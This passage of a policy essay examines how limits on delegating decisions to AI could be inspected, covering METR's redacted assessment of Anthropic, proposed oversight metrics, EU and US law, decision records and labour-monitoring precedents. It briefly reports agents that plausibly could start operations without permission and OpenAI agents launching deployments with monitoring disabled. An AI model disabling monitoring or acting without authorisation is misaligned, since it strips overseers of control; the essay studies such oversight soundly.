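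METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote in private. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public wording was accurate, but it would have been equally accurate for a figure of 1.3, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

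METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had no veto over METR's conclusions, but it could redact any non-public information from the published text. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether the findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

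The public therefore has to take much of the assessment on trust. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow research, which a government would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues more broadly that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of training and computing power are commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see this material when the public can't, and publish their reasoning about it.

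The reason is plausible. A rival that learned which training methods had worked would save months of experiments, and if AI is already advancing too fast, publishing those methods would speed it up further. But a company can give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and a reader who sees only a blank can't tell which it is hiding.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued for a stricter standard six weeks earlier. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should not also have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. She says that publishing the evidence lets rival companies copy safety methods that work, lets scientists who do not profit from faster AI join the debate, and helps readers tell whether an investigation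 was thorough or lenient. Cotra concedes that some redactions are unavoidable, but the November assessment falls well short of what she asked for.

METR was going to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but according to Pistillo and colleagues that task was dropped partway through the assessment. METR would have checked one of Anthropic's own published measurements, which covers a single week in July. A week that the company picks is weak evidence about the rest of the year, much like a dust sample taken on a day when the employer knows about the sampling. Anthropic also warns that safety research usually needs less computing power than training does, so even a verified share would not directly measure the company's effort on safety.

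### Four companies in the spring

Earlier in the year, METR had carried out a broader but shallower assessment. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the four weeks from 16 February. The pilot assessed the risk that agents inside these companies might start to run without people's knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how they used those models.

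METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small operation of this kind. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

The four companies let METR publish an unflattering conclusion and most of the evidence for it, but Anthropic later redacted evidence about how it does research. This fits a desire to protect trade secrets better than a fear of embarrassment, although two assessments of different subjects cannot settle the matter. It also suggests that an inspector of AI delegation would meet more secrecy the closer she came to a company's most important decisions, such as which line of research to pursue.

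### Asking the staff

Before it had this much access, METR reviewed a February 2026 risk report that relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's employees. In the report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey gave little evidence either way because it had too few respondents, poor framing and answer options that were too coarse. Earlier METR research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

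A single answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose 15 employees are asked whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and all 15 say no. Up to 18% of all staff might still say yes, at the usual 95% confidence level. If one of the 15 had left the question blank, the claim that all 15 said no would also be false.

METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's report because of evidence outside the report, including METR's own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report's evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report drew heavily on non-public material, some of which METR had seen, and that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

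Employees' impressions are even weaker evidence of who decides. The 50 analysts in Anthropic's trial seldom mentioned the agent that had swayed most of them, so a survey would have found very little delegation.

### Measures that would last longer

Pistillo and colleagues propose a standard that does not depend on ratios of work. They divide what companies hand over to agents into execution, review and decision-making. They think companies have almost finished handing over execution, such as writing code, so another measure of it would reveal little. Companies have handed over decision-making the least, and Pistillo and colleagues split it into setting the direction of research and authorising steps that are costly or hard to reverse. The table summarises the measures they suggest for review and decision-making.

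| Function | What a company would report |
|---|---|
| Review | The share of deliberately planted flaws that both the monitoring software and the human reviewers miss |
| Review | The time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy |
| Setting direction | The automation level of each kind of task, and any line of research in which AI leads every task |
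| Setting direction | The computing power that agents may spend on experiments at their own discretion, and their access to training runs and tests |
| Authorising | A list of decisions that only people may make |
| Authorising | The share of planted bad proposals that those people reject |
| Authorising | Every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway |

The first measure would fill a gap, because companies have begun to test their monitoring software with planted flaws but none has published a comparable test of the people who review its flags. The measure needs careful wording. If the software flags a flaw but nobody reads the flag, a company might count the flaw as caught because it did not get past both layers. At Anthropic, people read roughly one flag in 2,000.

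The second measure would expose such a case, because the time would still be counted. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before the company stopped the run. Delays could be much longer in a crisis. Reviewers who read 50 transcripts a week would need almost two years to work through 5,000 flags, although a company would presumably find more reviewers.

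The measures of authorisation come closest to a legal limit on AI delegation. A list of reserved decisions sets out who has formal authority, and the planted proposals test whether those people also have real authority. But a company makes few decisions as large as starting a major training run, so an evaluator could plant only a handful of bad proposals among them before everyone grew suspicious. That is too few to distinguish a careful committee from a fairly careless one.

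Pistillo and colleagues want a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to quickly turn these measures into a standard. Companies would then report to the government confidentially, publicly or both, and independent assessors would check the reports.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) had proposed 14 metrics eight months earlier. The paper starts from the "oversight gap", the oversight that AI research needs minus the oversight it gets. The need falls as agents make fewer errors, but rises as they produce more code and experiments per hour. The gap could therefore widen even if a company reviews as much as it did a year ago.

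Several of their metrics would help an inspector. One is the share of AI-produced code and analyses found to have defects, broken down by how closely people reviewed them. If reviewed work is defective as often as unreviewed work, the reviews may be achieving nothing, though people may also have chosen the riskiest work to review. Another is a list of the actions agents may take without human approval. Like a written policy on dismissals, the list would show only the authority the company grants.

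The metric most relevant to delegation is how much AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, such as which research to prioritise or whether to release a model. Chan and colleagues would measure it by surveying staff each time they make such a decision. That should work better than asking for general impressions months later, but METR's objections to surveys still apply, and staff may fail to notice what swayed them, as the analysts did.

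Computing costs as a share of research spending would be harder to fudge, because the figure comes from a company's accounts. If a company spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on researchers, the share is 80%. A rising share may mean that AI is replacing researchers, but the share would also rise if chips became more expensive.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive metrics confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. That would protect trade secrets and still show whether delegation was growing. But industry-wide totals would not help an inspector enforce a limit, because they do not show which company has broken it.

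### Rules that begin at release

Companies can decide how much to reveal partly because the law is vague about AI that they use only internally. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), Kwon and Casper find three weaknesses in American and European rules. It is unclear whether the rules cover internal systems. The rules require assessments at particular moments, but a company may change an internal system continuously. And regulators know far less than the company does about which systems it has and how it uses them.

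Pistillo and colleagues note that companies' reports on their models cover individual models at public release, not how the company organises its research. If a company let an AI agent choose its experiments from March and released the resulting model in September, the report could describe that model in detail and omit who had chosen the experiments.

California and New York already require AI developers to produce safety frameworks or similar documents, and companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have promised to send safety reports to the EU's AI Office. Pistillo and colleagues propose adding their measures to such documents. A duty to report matters more for internal research than for dismissals, because internal research has no equivalent of Marta, who received a letter and could appeal.

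### An invited inspector

METR's position at Anthropic differed from a labour inspector's in almost every respect except that both got through the door.

| | Labour inspector under Convention No. 81 | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | By right, at any hour | By agreement with the company |
| Notice | None required | The company knew when METR was there and what it was studying |
| Records | Those that the law requires the firm to keep | Those that the company chose to share |
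| Confidentiality | She may not reveal trade secrets, even after leaving the service | The company could redact any non-public information |
| Publication | Her service publishes yearly totals of visits, violations and penalties | METR published its conclusions about a named company |
| Sanction | She can start a prosecution and, in many countries, order changes | None |

In other respects, a labour inspector is worse placed than METR. Few inspectors could spend eleven weeks in one workplace or analyse the data that METR analysed. Inspectors can also demand only the records that the law requires, whereas METR saw internal forecasts and survey results that no law obliged Anthropic to keep.

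Secrecy does less damage to a labour inspection, however. An inspector who finds a false wage register can take it to court, where the employer can dispute it, so she does not need to make it public. METR cannot go to court and can change a company's behaviour only by persuading readers, so each redaction weakens its influence. It also could not insist on the check of computing power, whereas an employer who obstructs a labour inspector can be penalised. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment, which would put the redacted evidence before people with legal powers.

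The evaluators' independence is a separate worry. In Duflo and colleagues' experiment in Gujarat, auditors became far more truthful once they no longer depended on the factories they inspected. But the experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked at the same time, so it can't show which change mattered most.

METR is fairly independent of Anthropic financially. It took no fee from the company, and METR's *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million from funders in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess. But Anthropic chose METR and can decline to invite it back, so METR still depends on the company for access. An evaluator that fears losing access has much the same reason to be lenient as one that fears losing a fee.

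METR's record is somewhat reassuring, because it published its harsh review of the February report in May and Anthropic still let it in that August. But nobody has repeated its measurements, and nobody outside Anthropic can, because most of the key evidence is redacted. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and already works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consultancy Accenture. If two evaluators examined the same records separately, the overlap between their findings would give a rough estimate of how many problems both had missed, as with Ana and Ben's visits to the same workplaces. The estimate would be more credible if somebody other than Anthropic chose the evaluators.

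## What a national inspectorate for AI delegation would need

METR entered Anthropic by invitation, but a national inspectorate would have to enter organisations that don't want it there. Suppose a benefits agency receives 60,000 claims a month and refuses 12,000, under a law that lets software grant a benefit but requires a person to decide every refusal. Besides the tests of reviewers already described, inspectors would need a clear rule, a record of how each decision was made, access to that record, and a sanction they could impose even if the record were missing.

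### Reserving particular decisions

Inspectors can check a reserved decision, meaning one that the law requires a person to make, more easily than a general limit on AI use, which would have them looking for every use of AI in the agency, from spelling correction to fraud scores. If refusals are reserved, inspectors can count them, and every refused claimant should have a letter. Reserving only refusals also limits the workload, because officials then have to decide 12,000 claims a month instead of 60,000. Software will sometimes grant a benefit wrongly, but that mistake doesn't leave anyone without an income.

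Some laws already limit which decisions can be left to software. Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has forbidden health insurers to let software refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another licensed professional must decide, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will apply a narrower rule to police who use software to identify people from recorded images. They will not be allowed to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the software's output. They will also have to document each use in the police file, show that record to regulators on request and report on their use every year.

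An agency could get round a badly drafted list by leaving a claim undecided for months, or by closing it because the claimant missed a deadline for sending a document, without ever recording a refusal. The list should therefore include closing a claim without a decision, as well as reducing, ending or reclaiming a benefit.

The list should also avoid the word "AI". Stan reports that most of the software in the OECD's survey of managers was not AI, and that the OECD warned that rules written for AI would not cover it. If AI is defined narrowly, an agency with a program like Michigan's MiDAS, which compared two sets of reports, could truthfully deny using it. A law that requires a person to decide would apply whether or not the software counts as AI.

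Officials could also sign every refusal but let software make the decisions that shape them. Software that may lower the score at which it recommends refusal can change thousands of outcomes at once. Pistillo and colleagues have a similar worry about AI companies. Their examples of decisions to reserve for humans include weakening the oversight of AI agents, as well as more obvious ones such as approving a costly training run or releasing a model. They add that Anthropic is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but has not said which ones. An inspector could not enforce such a promise until the company named the decisions.

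### What the record should contain

Article 26 will require organisations that use high-risk AI to keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. These logs may show what the software proposed but not what the official did next. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many teams offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would identify the reviewer and state what she may decide, what should make her intervene and whom she should alert.

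That describes how the office is supposed to work. An inspector also needs a decision record for each refusal, showing who or what proposed it and what the official did before approving it.

| Field | How an inspector could use it |
|---|---|
| Case number, date and outcome | Match the record to the claimant's letter |
| The software's version and its original proposal | Count how often reviewers changed the proposal |
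| What the reviewer had on screen, including any summary | Compare it with the full file |
| The reviewer's name, and when she opened and closed the file | Compare the total time with the payroll |
| Her reasons, and whether software drafted them | Question her about the case |
| The result of any appeal | Find mistakes that the review missed |

The software that proposes refusals should not also write these records. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and that Anthropic acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable its monitoring. A separate program would be safer, though someone at the agency could still tamper with it.

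The agency would normally keep the records, so it could alter them before a visit. This is less of a problem in Greece, where employers' records of staff working hours go straight to the ministry. Sending the ministry 12,000 people's medical and financial details every month would be hard to justify, but the agency could send a cryptographic fingerprint instead. This is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. With a fingerprint of each day's records, the inspectorate could detect any later alteration without holding the records themselves, but it could not detect a record that was false from the start.

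Six months is too short a time to keep records. An inspector who came every five years would find records for only a tenth of the refusals since the last visit. By the time claimants in Michigan sued, a six-month log of the earliest cases would have been gone. The agency should keep each record at least until the claimant can no longer appeal or sue.

### Matching the records with other evidence

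Decision records prove little if the agency writes them only for cases it handled properly, or invents them. An inspector can check them against documents kept for other purposes, just as a labour inspector might compare a clothing factory's wage register with its delivery notes.

| Comparison | The agency's records | The other evidence | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing time and payroll | 12,000 refusals at 25 minutes each, or 5,000 hours | 12 reviewers at 140 hours each, or 1,680 hours | Another office lent staff |
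| Software use and the supplier's invoice | Software assessed 20,000 claims | The supplier billed for 60,000 assessments | The agency ran tests or repeated assessments |
| Decisions and claims received | 44,000 grants and 12,000 refusals, with no change in the backlog | 60,000 new claims | 4,000 claimants withdrew |

In 1,680 hours, the reviewers could have spent 25 minutes on each of about 4,000 refusals, a third of the total. If they reviewed all 12,000, they spent an average of 8.4 minutes on each. An official can make reviews look longer by keeping ten files open at once, and a script can do the same by delaying forty signatures in parallel. Comparing review times with total paid hours catches this inflation, which a simple check of review times would miss.

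The mismatch shows that the recorded times are wrong, but the reviews may still have been adequate. If 8,000 of the refusals concerned people whose income was plainly over the limit, and each took two minutes to review, the reviewers had about 21 minutes for each of the other 4,000, which might be enough. The inspector would still want to know why the agency had recorded 25 minutes for every refusal.

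The 4,000 missing claims may be the most serious finding. Some claimants may have found work and withdrawn, but software may also have closed claims when people did not reply to a message, much as Michigan's system issued fraud findings when people did not reply. The inspector could telephone 50 of the claimants and ask why their claims ended.

The supplier's invoice is a weaker check because many suppliers charge a flat fee, so they would have to provide a usage log instead. Payroll figures are harder to falsify because the agency also reports wages to the tax authority. The ILO recommends formal agreements through which labour inspectorates get data from ministries and other bodies to identify high-risk activities. With a similar agreement, an inspectorate could compare refusals with reviewers' hours at every agency and insurer, and visit those with the largest discrepancies.

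### Entry, queries and private interviews

An inspector would arrive without notice and first order the agency to stop deleting data. She would then search the case system herself through a read-only account, because a table prepared by the agency might leave out rows. She would choose 50 refusals at random from the letters the agency had sent, since a sample drawn from the decision records would miss any refusal that had no record. She would then speak alone with the officials who signed those letters.

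European law already provides many of these powers, although legislators designed them mainly for checking products. The AI Act relies on market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether goods such as toys and machinery comply with EU rules. EU product law lets them enter business premises and inspect without notice. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, they may do some inspections remotely, and suppliers of high-risk AI must give them full access to documentation and training data.

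They can get the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements and other tests and audits have failed to settle the question. An inspector of AI delegation would seldom need it, because the code and training data might help explain why the software recommends refusing a claim but cannot show whether an official read the file.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has powers that fit this task better. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets the Office's officials enter premises, copy data, question staff and seal records during an inspection. They can also order a company to explain its AI system and keep the data the officials need. A company that refuses an inspection risks a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of refusal. The regulation does not expressly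 let officials question staff in private.

However, the AI Office could not use these powers at the benefits agency. With some exceptions, it supervises AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. An organisation that only uses such a system stays under national supervision unless it belongs to the same corporate group as the maker.

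Labour inspectors have at most a supporting role. Authorities that enforce EU law on fundamental rights may obtain documentation created under the AI Act if they need it for their own work. Since July they must request it through the market surveillance authority, though they keep any power they already had to ask a firm directly. A labour inspectorate that enforces the rules against discrimination could probably obtain documentation this way.

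The ILO, however, advises governments not to give labour inspectors responsibilities beyond working conditions and the protection of workers. That mandate covers a dismissal such as Marta's but not a refused benefit, so a country that reserved both decisions for people would need either a second inspectorate or a new one that covered both.

### When the European duties begin

National authorities have had enforcement powers since August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that enforcement can start only where governments have set up those authorities. The EU has also postponed most of the duties they would enforce at a benefits agency.

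| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | National authorities' enforcement powers |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses on the Act's list, including public benefits and employment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The duties do not apply to a high-risk system that a supplier puts on the market before they begin, unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model, so a supplier that sells the first copy in November 2027 could keep selling that model unchanged to private firms for years. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption in 2030.

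The Act also treats similar refusals differently. The European Commission's examples of high-risk AI include a system that assesses unemployment benefit claims and makes a recommendation, so an agency could not escape the Act by having an official sign each refusal. For insurers, the list reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu names only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. An insurer that used software to pick out claims for refusal, as Cigna did, would apparently fall outside that entry.

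Even where the duties apply, they require competent human oversight but do not require a person to decide every refusal. A legislature that wanted that rule would have to add it.

### American proposals

The American bills that come closest to inspection concern companies that develop AI, not agencies and insurers that use it. Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits. Such bodies, which advocates now call independent verification organisations, could probably hire experts faster than a ministry. But if developers choose and pay their own verifiers, the arrangement will resemble the one that produced unreliable pollution audits in Gujarat.

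The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that has not become law, would also establish independent verification organisations, according to Pistillo and colleagues. It would require developers of the most advanced AI to produce safety frameworks, and it would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

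Government evaluators would have a right of entry, which METR lacked, but they would not be inspecting the places where benefits are refused. State insurance regulators already examine how insurers handle claims, so they are a more promising starting point for checking those refusals.

### People who could report a breach

A refused claimant, like a dismissed worker, may see only a letter. OnLabor points out that even employees may not know what data their employer's system uses, let alone the grounds for a particular decision. From December 2027, the AI Act will require organisations to tell people when they use listed high-risk AI to make, or help make, decisions about them, including when an official signs a refusal on the software's advice. But if every letter carries the same sentence about AI, people will learn to ignore it. A letter that told claimants how to get the record of their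 own decision would help them more.

Reviewers know more than claimants, but they signed the letters, and they are unlikely to report signing files unread if the law punishes them for it. The penalty should therefore fall on the agency that set the pace of work. Competition authorities deal with a similar problem by sparing the first member of a cartel who confesses. Engineers at the supplier may also know, for example, that the agency asked for a button to approve forty refusals at once.

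Whistleblowers already have some protection. The AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. If an employer dismisses or demotes someone after a report, it must prove it had another reason. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects some employees of frontier AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but it would not protect a claims reviewer at an insurer.

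A new national rule on refusals would need its own protection for whistleblowers. With only 12 reviewers, the agency might guess who had complained, unless inspectors made enough routine visits that it couldn't tell whether a complaint had prompted one.

### When the record is missing

An agency could defeat every check described so far by keeping no records. To prevent this, the law could presume that software made any refusal for which the agency has no decision record, and require the agency to pay the benefit until a person decides the claim. Santoro and Stone proposed a similar presumption for dismissals. Since records sometimes get lost, the agency could still rebut the presumption with other evidence.

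Suppose a proper review takes an official 20 minutes and costs €10, while the benefit is €800 a month. If a missing record costs the agency one month's payment, by the deterrence condition, skipping the review and the record saves money only if fewer than one in 80 such cases is discovered. Inspectors alone might not find that many. But claimants would have a good reason to ask for their own records, so the agency's risk would no longer depend mainly on how often inspectors visited.

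This presumption penalises only missing records, so the agency would have a strong incentive to produce a tidy record for every refusal, even those nobody had reviewed. Falsifying a record should therefore carry a higher penalty than having none. The AI Act does the opposite, with maximum fines for companies of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for misleading an authority, and €15 million or 3% for breaking most of the duties on high-risk AI.

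Each EU country decides how far authorities may fine its public bodies. Even where fines are allowed, a fine on a benefits agency would move money from one part of the government to another. But an order to decide claims again and pay what the agency owes would compensate the people it had wrongly refused.

### What inspection would cost

A record of which pages an official opened, and for how long, is a form of workplace surveillance, and a manager could use it to press slow readers to sign faster. The law could forbid managers to use the records for pay or discipline and let them see only office totals. But inspectors would still need the individual entries, so the agency would have to collect them, and staff would have to trust the agency not to look at them.

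Trade secrets should cause less trouble here than in an inspection of Anthropic, because inspectors mainly need to know what the software proposed and what the reviewer did, not how the supplier trained the model. The claimants' files are more sensitive, so inspectors would need a strict duty of confidentiality and should copy only the cases in their sample.

Expertise is scarce. The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because member states were late setting up their authorities and technical standards were not ready. If an inspection took four people two weeks, a hundred inspectors each working 44 weeks a year could make 550 inspections a year. If 50,000 organisations made reserved decisions, the inspectors would reach about 1% of those organisations each year, close to the rate at which the US safety regulator inspects workplaces. The AI Office can appoint outside experts and recover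 its costs from companies that break the rules, and a national inspectorate could do the same.

Small firms would find record-keeping harder than large ones. The AI Act lets small suppliers run simpler quality management systems but, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, does not exempt them from the other requirements for high-risk systems. Exempting firms with few staff from recording reserved decisions would be a mistake, because an insurer that had automated nearly everything might have ten employees and refuse 100,000 claims a year. The number of decisions is a better basis for setting the requirements. A warehouse that dismisses three people a month could fill in a one-page form for each, while the insurer would need a full logging system.

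### What would stay hidden

Officials could still consult chatbots on their own phones. The agency can block chatbots on its computers and forbid phones at desks, but staff who work from home could get around both measures. Even the AI Office's power of entry covers only business premises. Colleagues might report the practice if they knew about it, and an official who could not explain her decisions in a private interview would arouse suspicion.

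An agency can also download a model and run it on its own machines, which leaves no supplier invoices or logs. Inspectors could look for the hardware and ask the technical staff, but a small model needs only a good laptop. The comparison with the payroll would still work, because it does not depend on finding the AI. Twelve reviewers cannot do 5,000 hours of reading in a month. The comparison fails only if the agency employs enough reviewers and they spend their time waiting, or reading files and then copying the model's answer.

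AI can also influence an agency's decisions before any are recorded. Suppose the agency's managers ask a chatbot to draft guidance on what counts as a genuine search for work, and adopt the draft unchanged. Officials read every file carefully, apply the guidance and write honest records. They might catch every error an inspector planted, yet the chatbot's draft would have determined how strictly the agency treats thousands of people. The legislature could add the adoption of guidance to the list of reserved decisions. The managers would then have to sign the draft, and the inspector would have to find out whether they had thought about it before signing.

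## Checking limits on AI delegation between countries

Even if a government gave its inspectors every power described so far, a rival government would have only the first government's word that they used them. The rival's officers cannot enter the benefits agency, question its reviewers or demand its payroll. The ILO would not solve this problem, because it supervises states mainly by reading their reports. A few trade arrangements have gone further and let outsiders enter foreign workplaces, or at least have their questions asked there.

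### International monitors in Cambodia

In 1999, when the United States had quotas on garment imports from each country, it offered to raise Cambodia's by up to 14% a year, and later 18%, if the country's factories broadly kept to labour law. Cambodia didn't want an American monitor, but the United States needed one it could trust, so the two governments turned to the ILO. Its monitoring programme, Better Factories Cambodia, began in 2001 and still runs.

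The bonus depended on the industry as a whole, so an owner who shut the monitors out could have profited from other owners' good behaviour. The Cambodian government prevented this by requiring exporters to admit the monitors. The quotas ended in 2005, but the requirement remained, and foreign clothing brands wanted the monitors' findings.

Access was acceptable partly because everyone involved gained from it. The monitors also answered to an organisation in which Cambodians had a say. According to a statement from Better Factories Cambodia (2026), the programme's advisory committee includes two ministries, three industry associations and several union confederations. The monitors could not fine or prosecute anyone, so owners had less to fear from them than from public inspectors.

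Monitors from Better Factories Cambodia visit factories often. The programme's transparency report (Better Factories Cambodia, 2017) lists 1,580 assessments of 579 garment factories since 2014, or nearly three per factory in about three years, a far higher rate than the US safety regulator's. The monitors made unannounced visits to 364 factories in 2023 (Better Factories Cambodia, 2025), and Better Work's *Reports and Publications* lists 421 assessments of garment factories and 96 of factories making bags and travel goods in 2025.

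These figures show the monitors' coverage but not how much they detect. The export condition does not bind workshops that sew for exporters, and Clean Clothes Campaign describes subcontractors of this kind that evade monitoring. Human Rights Watch's *Better Factories Cambodia* relays workers' and activists' concerns about the monitors' methods. Two Cambodian unions and the rights group CENTRAL have disputed the programme's findings on the freedom to form unions, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A monitor can see a locked fire exit on any visit, but pressure on a union organiser leaves much less evidence, and AI delegation is closer to the second case.

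### Complaints across the North American border

The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since July 2020, relies on complaints instead of regular visits. Its Rapid Response Labor Mechanism protects workers' rights to form unions and bargain collectively, and it targets a single workplace. Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* (2026) describes the procedure for a complaint about a Mexican factory:

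1. Anyone may petition a US government committee, which has 30 days to decide whether the evidence is credible.
2. If it is, the United States asks Mexico to review the case. It usually also stops finalising the customs duties on the factory's goods, so the importer does not know what it will owe.
3. Mexico has 10 days to accept and 45 days to finish the review, which its own labour ministry carries out.
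4. The two governments try to agree on a remedy. If they fail, the United States may take the case to a panel of labour experts.
5. If the panel finds a violation, the United States may withdraw the factory's tariff benefits or penalise its goods, and after repeated violations it may refuse them entry.

No American official inspects the factory in step 3. That made the mechanism easier for Mexico to accept, as did access to the American market and Mexico's existing labour law reforms. A panel, however, can visit a workplace. One visited the Camino Rojo mine in Mexico in December 2025 and found a severe denial of workers' rights the following March, according to ICPA's *Labor* (2026), a tracker by an association of trade compliance professionals. Of the three cases panels have decided, they found violations in two and lacked jurisdiction in the third.

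The access is unequal. Mexico can bring a claim about an American workplace only if that workplace is already under an enforced order of the US labour board, and every case so far has concerned Mexico. Two rivals of equal strength would be unlikely to agree to such terms.

El Economista's *EU activa el Mecanismo Laboral de Respuesta Rápida del T-MEC contra Polygroup* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the United States opened the 54th case under the trade agreement's rapid response labour mechanism, against a maker of plastic goods in Chihuahua. A week earlier, Mexico's labour ministry had counted 52 cases. According to La Capital's *STPS defiende avances del T-MEC y rechaza interpretación de casos* (2026), the ministry said it had finished 49 investigations and found no sign of a violation in 14 of them, and that 33 cases were closed. The ministry was responding to El Economista's *Concluye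 plan de reparación en 4 de 52 casos del T-MEC* (2026), which found only four cases in which the agreed remediation was reported as finished. Both counts can be right, because many cases end without a formal remediation plan.

The mechanism has helped workers, but on a small scale. USTR, the US trade office, says it had directly benefited nearly 45,000 workers by 2025, in a country with more than five million manufacturing workers. Of the 32 cases concluded by August 2025, Brookings counts 11 in which workers gained a new union or a new or revised collective agreement. The procedure has also become slower. According to El Economista's *Mecanismo Laboral del T-MEC triplica sus tiempos y acumula récord histórico* (2026), the two cases from 2021 took 62 and 133 days, while some from 2024 took up to 580. That is still faster than under an earlier US agreement with Central America, where a complaint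 about Guatemala took nine years and failed because the panel did not find that weak enforcement had affected trade.

When the accused state runs the investigation, it can be hard to tell whether its finding is right, as a case at a tyre factory in Jalisco shows. Mexico's review concluded that the factory, Corporación de Occidente, had not denied workers their rights. The two governments nevertheless agreed on a plan to give 12 dismissed workers their jobs back or severance pay. The ministry may have missed a violation, or the company may have paid to end the dispute. Unions quoted in Maquila Solidarity Network's *Improved protections for labour rights must be included in the trade negotiations* complain of flawed investigations, while Mexican employers and union leaders in El Economista's *Patrones y sindicatos urgen una revisión trilateral para el Mecanismo Laboral* (2026) want strict rules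 of evidence.

A similar mechanism for AI delegation would lack two things that this one depends on. A union organiser who loses her job usually knows why and has a union to write the petition, whereas Marta has only a letter with a manager's name on it. The United States can also hold a shipment of tyres at the border, but it can't do that with an insurer's refused claims or a ministry's decisions. The mechanism would work best for exporters of goods, and an AI treaty could copy it fairly directly for them.

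### Checking the inspectorate instead

The European Union uses tariffs to influence other states through a scheme called GSP+, which removes duties on most products from poorer countries that ratify and apply a list of treaties. From 2027 that list will include Convention No. 81, so a country that wants the tariff cuts will have to commit to a labour inspectorate with the powers the Convention sets out.

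EU officials read the findings of the ILO and United Nations bodies, question the government and visit the country, but they have no right to enter a factory. Governments accept this because they apply for the tariff scheme themselves and because the questions concern treaties they have already ratified. The EU can withdraw the tariff cuts if a government breaks its commitments. It withdrew Sri Lanka's in 2010 over human rights treaties and restored them in 2017.

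An AI treaty could work the same way. An outsider can judge a country's inspectorate more easily than what that country's managers are thinking, because inspectors have budgets, publish the number of their visits and take cases to court. A state that saw its rival's inspectorate prosecute large firms for rubber-stamping would have some reason to believe that the rule was being enforced. But the rival could exempt its army, as the 1995 Protocol to Convention No. 81 lets states do with labour inspection, and outsiders would then learn nothing about the army's use of AI from the inspectorate's reports.

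### Showing enough without showing too much

Political scientists have studied the same difficulty in arms control. Coe and Vaynman (2020) ask why rival states rarely agree not to arm against each other, even though both would save money. They trace this mainly to monitoring, which has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying but endangers that state if it reveals too much. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* explains that the information used to check an agreement can also expose other capabilities or targets.

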